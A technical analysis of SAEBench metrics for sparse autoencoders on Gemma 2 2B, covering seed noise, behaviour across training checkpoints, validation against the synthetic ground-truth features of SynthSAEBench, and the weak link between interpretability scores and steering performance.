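A metric is imprecise if its score varies for the same SAE or if noise hides the differences between SAEs. Even a very precise metric is invalid if a better score doesn't mean better latents.

In May 2026, Chanin audited six SAEBench tests for both problems, counting the two versions of sparse probing separately. Chanin had worked on SAEBench's absorption test and helped create the synthetic model used in the audit. The audit leaves out the absorption test because that test detects one particular failure instead of measuring overall quality.

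To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs that a researcher tests once each have to differ by more than

$$|\Delta| = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 95% level. The factor is 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

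| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
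| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A single TPP run with 50 latents removed can't distinguish an SAE that scores 0.09 from one that scores 0.17. The automated interpretability figure is for 1,000 latents per SAE, and the noise was larger in a check with only 200. Korznikov and colleagues used 200 latents and found a gap of 0.02 between trained SAEs and their Soft-Frozen baseline, so that gap may be noise.

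### Following the tests through training

Chanin then trained four quite different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested each one at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with $k$ of 50 and 100. For every metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations.

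| Metric | Spread between SAEs divided by fluctuation |
|---|---|
| MSE, explained variance | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| Cross-entropy loss with the SAE spliced in | 8.4 |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents removed | 3.5–3.9 |
| Sparse probing | 2.8–4.2 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| RAVEL cause and isolation | 0.7–1.0 |

The logged metrics take the top three rows, and no interpretability test separated the SAEs as cleanly as MSE.

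With 50 or more latents removed, SCR and TPP also got worse during training for all four SAEs. At SCR's standard setting of ten latents, the score of the BatchTopK SAE with $k = 50$ fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 from the end of warm-up to the end of the run. This total drop is about half of the 0.174 in the reseeding table, which is for a different SAE.

Chanin treats a falling score as a fault in the test. This assumes that more training makes an SAE better, which isn't guaranteed, because the training loss favours some incorrect dictionaries. But scores on sparse probing, RAVEL disentangle and automated interpretability all improved throughout training, so the simplest explanation is that SCR and TPP are at fault.

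### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most decisions about training are between similar SAEs, and the tests are much weaker at telling these apart. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, which made 12 runs of 300 million tokens. The variants differed only in $n$, the number of smaller nested dictionaries sampled at each training step, which ranged from one to four. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin split the variance in the scores into differences between variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes between checkpoints of the same run.

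If the scores were pure noise, the variants' share would exceed 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 0.20, and four of those were basic metrics that a training loop can log. The table shows those seven and four others. Its last column is the average rank correlation between the orderings from different seeds, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

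| Metric | Share of variance between variants | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of live latents | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity of activation and reconstruction | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| MSE | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy loss with the SAE spliced in | 0.16 | 0.73 |
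| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.09 | −0.20 |

The two loss-based metrics didn't pass, but they may be more precise than their shares suggest. Real improvement during training counts as variation between checkpoints, which lowers the share of any metric that is still improving. KL divergence ordered the variants nearly the same way for every seed.

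The tests weren't strongly correlated with each other either. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.44 among the four dissimilar SAEs, but 0.08 among the Matryoshka variants. Sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten were negatively correlated, at −0.4.

This result is evidence only that MSE is precise. For every seed, MSE ranked the variant with $n = 1$ first and the one with $n = 4$ last. This is expected, because each extra nested dictionary in the Matryoshka design takes weight away from the full reconstruction. Choosing architectures by MSE would therefore rule out Matryoshka training altogether, whereas sae-probes with five latents ranked $n = 2$ first for all three seeds.

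### Checking against true features

Metrics are easiest to validate when researchers know the features, so *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from known ones. Its standard model produces 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 feature directions, with about 34 present at a time. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 form trees in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is presumably true of any SAE trained on a real language model.

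Two scores compare an SAE with the known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that maximise total similarity, and averages the similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is a latent's decoder direction, $d_i$ is the direction of the feature paired with it, and $m$ is the number of latents. The other score is F1, which measures how well a latent's firing matches the presence of its nearest feature. MCC therefore tests the decoder and F1 mostly tests the encoder.

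*SynthSAEBench* reports results for five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. Ranking these two architectures by explained variance would therefore put them in the wrong order.

A further experiment suggests why matching pursuit scores so well. The number of features stayed at 16,384 while the number of entries in the activation varied from 256 to 1,536. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer entries. More overlap raised matching pursuit's explained variance but lowered its MCC and F1, and it lowered the explained variance of every other architecture. Matching pursuit's more flexible encoder apparently finds combinations of overlapping directions that fit the activation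 without being the features that produced it. Making features more strongly correlated also raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as the earlier work on mixed latents would predict.

Korznikov and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark, where their Matryoshka SAEs came last on both explained variance and feature recovery. They tested at an L0 of 20, and Matryoshka SAEs do badly on this benchmark at low L0, apparently because many of their latents die. They also scored each true feature by its nearest latent instead of pairing features and latents one to one. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested which does.

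Latents from every architecture detected the features less accurately than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled activations. The best F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for the classifiers. Raising L0 made latents fire on more of the right tokens but also on more of the wrong ones.

### Which tests track the true features

Chanin used the same synthetic model to check the tests, with 35 trained SAEs and a perfect SAE built from the first 4,096 true features. Chanin left out automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model. The table gives the rank correlation between each remaining test's scores and the true quality of the trained SAEs.

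| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, although Chanin's criterion is lenient because a test passes if it tracks either MCC or F1. Sparse probing also stops distinguishing between SAEs when their scores are near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

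The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR with ten latents removed, although this metric looks acceptable in the table. This is probably because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for a simple concept, so removing ten also removes nine that the classifier may need. The correlation between SCR and MCC also varied widely across variants of the synthetic model, from −0.10 to 0.90, though with only five trained SAEs per variant.

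Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP at all. SAEBench's comparison of architectures relied on both, but Matryoshka SAEs also did better on absorption and sparse probing, so their advantage doesn't depend on SCR or TPP.

In another check, Chanin showed what the remaining tests miss by shuffling the decoder directions of a public SAE, so that each latent fired on the same tokens as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

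| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The broken SAE got the same probing and automated interpretability scores as the original. Its explained variance should drop sharply, though, because every active latent would add the wrong vector. A random encoder with the same L0 scored about 0.74 on probing, so a score near that isn't evidence of a weak but meaningful SAE. The random encoder's automated interpretability score was 0.694, close to what a judge would get by always answering "no".

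### Where each logged metric stands

| Logged metric | Precision | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| MSE and explained variance | The best of the metrics tested on different architectures, and the same order for every seed on similar SAEs | Useful within one training run, misleading between architectures |
| Cross-entropy loss, from which loss recovered is calculated, and KL divergence | High between architectures, less clear between similar SAEs | Untested against true features. In SAEBench, loss recovered and the interpretability tests ranked architectures differently |
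| Dead fraction | The clearest separation of the Matryoshka variants | Little direct evidence, though dead latents seem to explain the drop in Matryoshka SAEs' scores at low L0 |
| L0 | Nearly exact with enough tokens, and often fixed in advance | Not a measure of quality, since different tests favour different values |

Chanin's correlations with true features cover only sparse probing, SCR and TPP, so the validity column for explained variance relies on *SynthSAEBench* and *SAEBench*, which compare SAEs with different architectures. When two SAEs have the same architecture and L0 but one has trained longer, higher explained variance probably means better latents, since scores on the more reliable tests also rose throughout Chanin's runs.

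### Interpretability and steering

Some researchers want latents for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations. For latent $f$, the model continues from

$$x + \alpha\, m_f\, w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the decoder direction, $m_f$ is a typical scale such as the latent's maximum strength, and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its steering score. The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, which a language model gave the steered text for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. A zero on any rating makes the steering score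 zero.

More interpretable SAEs tended to steer better, but the association was weak, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, when L0 was about 50, and it fell as L0 rose. At an L0 of about 520 it was −0.22, which is not significantly different from zero with 15 SAEs.

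The shuffled-decoder results suggest why automated interpretability scores are only weakly linked to steering. The scores depend only on when a latent fires, while steering uses only its decoder direction and scale, so a latent can have an accurate description but a decoder direction that steers poorly.

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low out of a maximum of 2. Interpretability didn't predict how much an SAE gained from this selection (correlation −0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering latents. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because they measured the gain as a percentage of the original score. More interpretable SAEs tended to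 start with higher scores, so the same absolute improvement counts as a smaller gain for them.

### What periodic tests would add, and their cost

Reconstruction metrics are worth logging during training. They need little compute, barely fluctuate, and catch broken runs that the interpretability tests miss, such as one where the decoder no longer matches its encoder. Within one run, they also improve along with the better tests. But they don't help with choosing the architecture, width and L0, the most important choices before a run starts, because reconstruction metrics and the tests give conflicting results on these choices.

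Running every test at every checkpoint would take far too much compute. Chanin's 16 SAEs took about 84 hours to train on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and testing their checkpoints took 500 to 650 hours. *SAEBench* reports about 65 minutes of testing for one SAE with 16,000 latents on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, plus 107 minutes of setup that later SAEs can reuse. The absorption test takes 26 of the 65 minutes, and the total excludes RAVEL.

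A small selection of these tests can be run during training without adding much time. Sae-probes takes 5 to 15 minutes on an H100 once the language model's activations are stored, so running it at five checkpoints of a 12-hour training run adds between 3% and 10% to the run's length. There is little reason to run it more often, because *SAEBench* found that many scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million of 500 million tokens.

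Sae-probes doesn't test the decoder, so RAVEL is worth running once at the end, which takes another 20 to 40 minutes. But SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B, because its prompts and entities are specific to that model. Comparing two similar SAEs also requires several training seeds for each, which multiplies both training and testing time.
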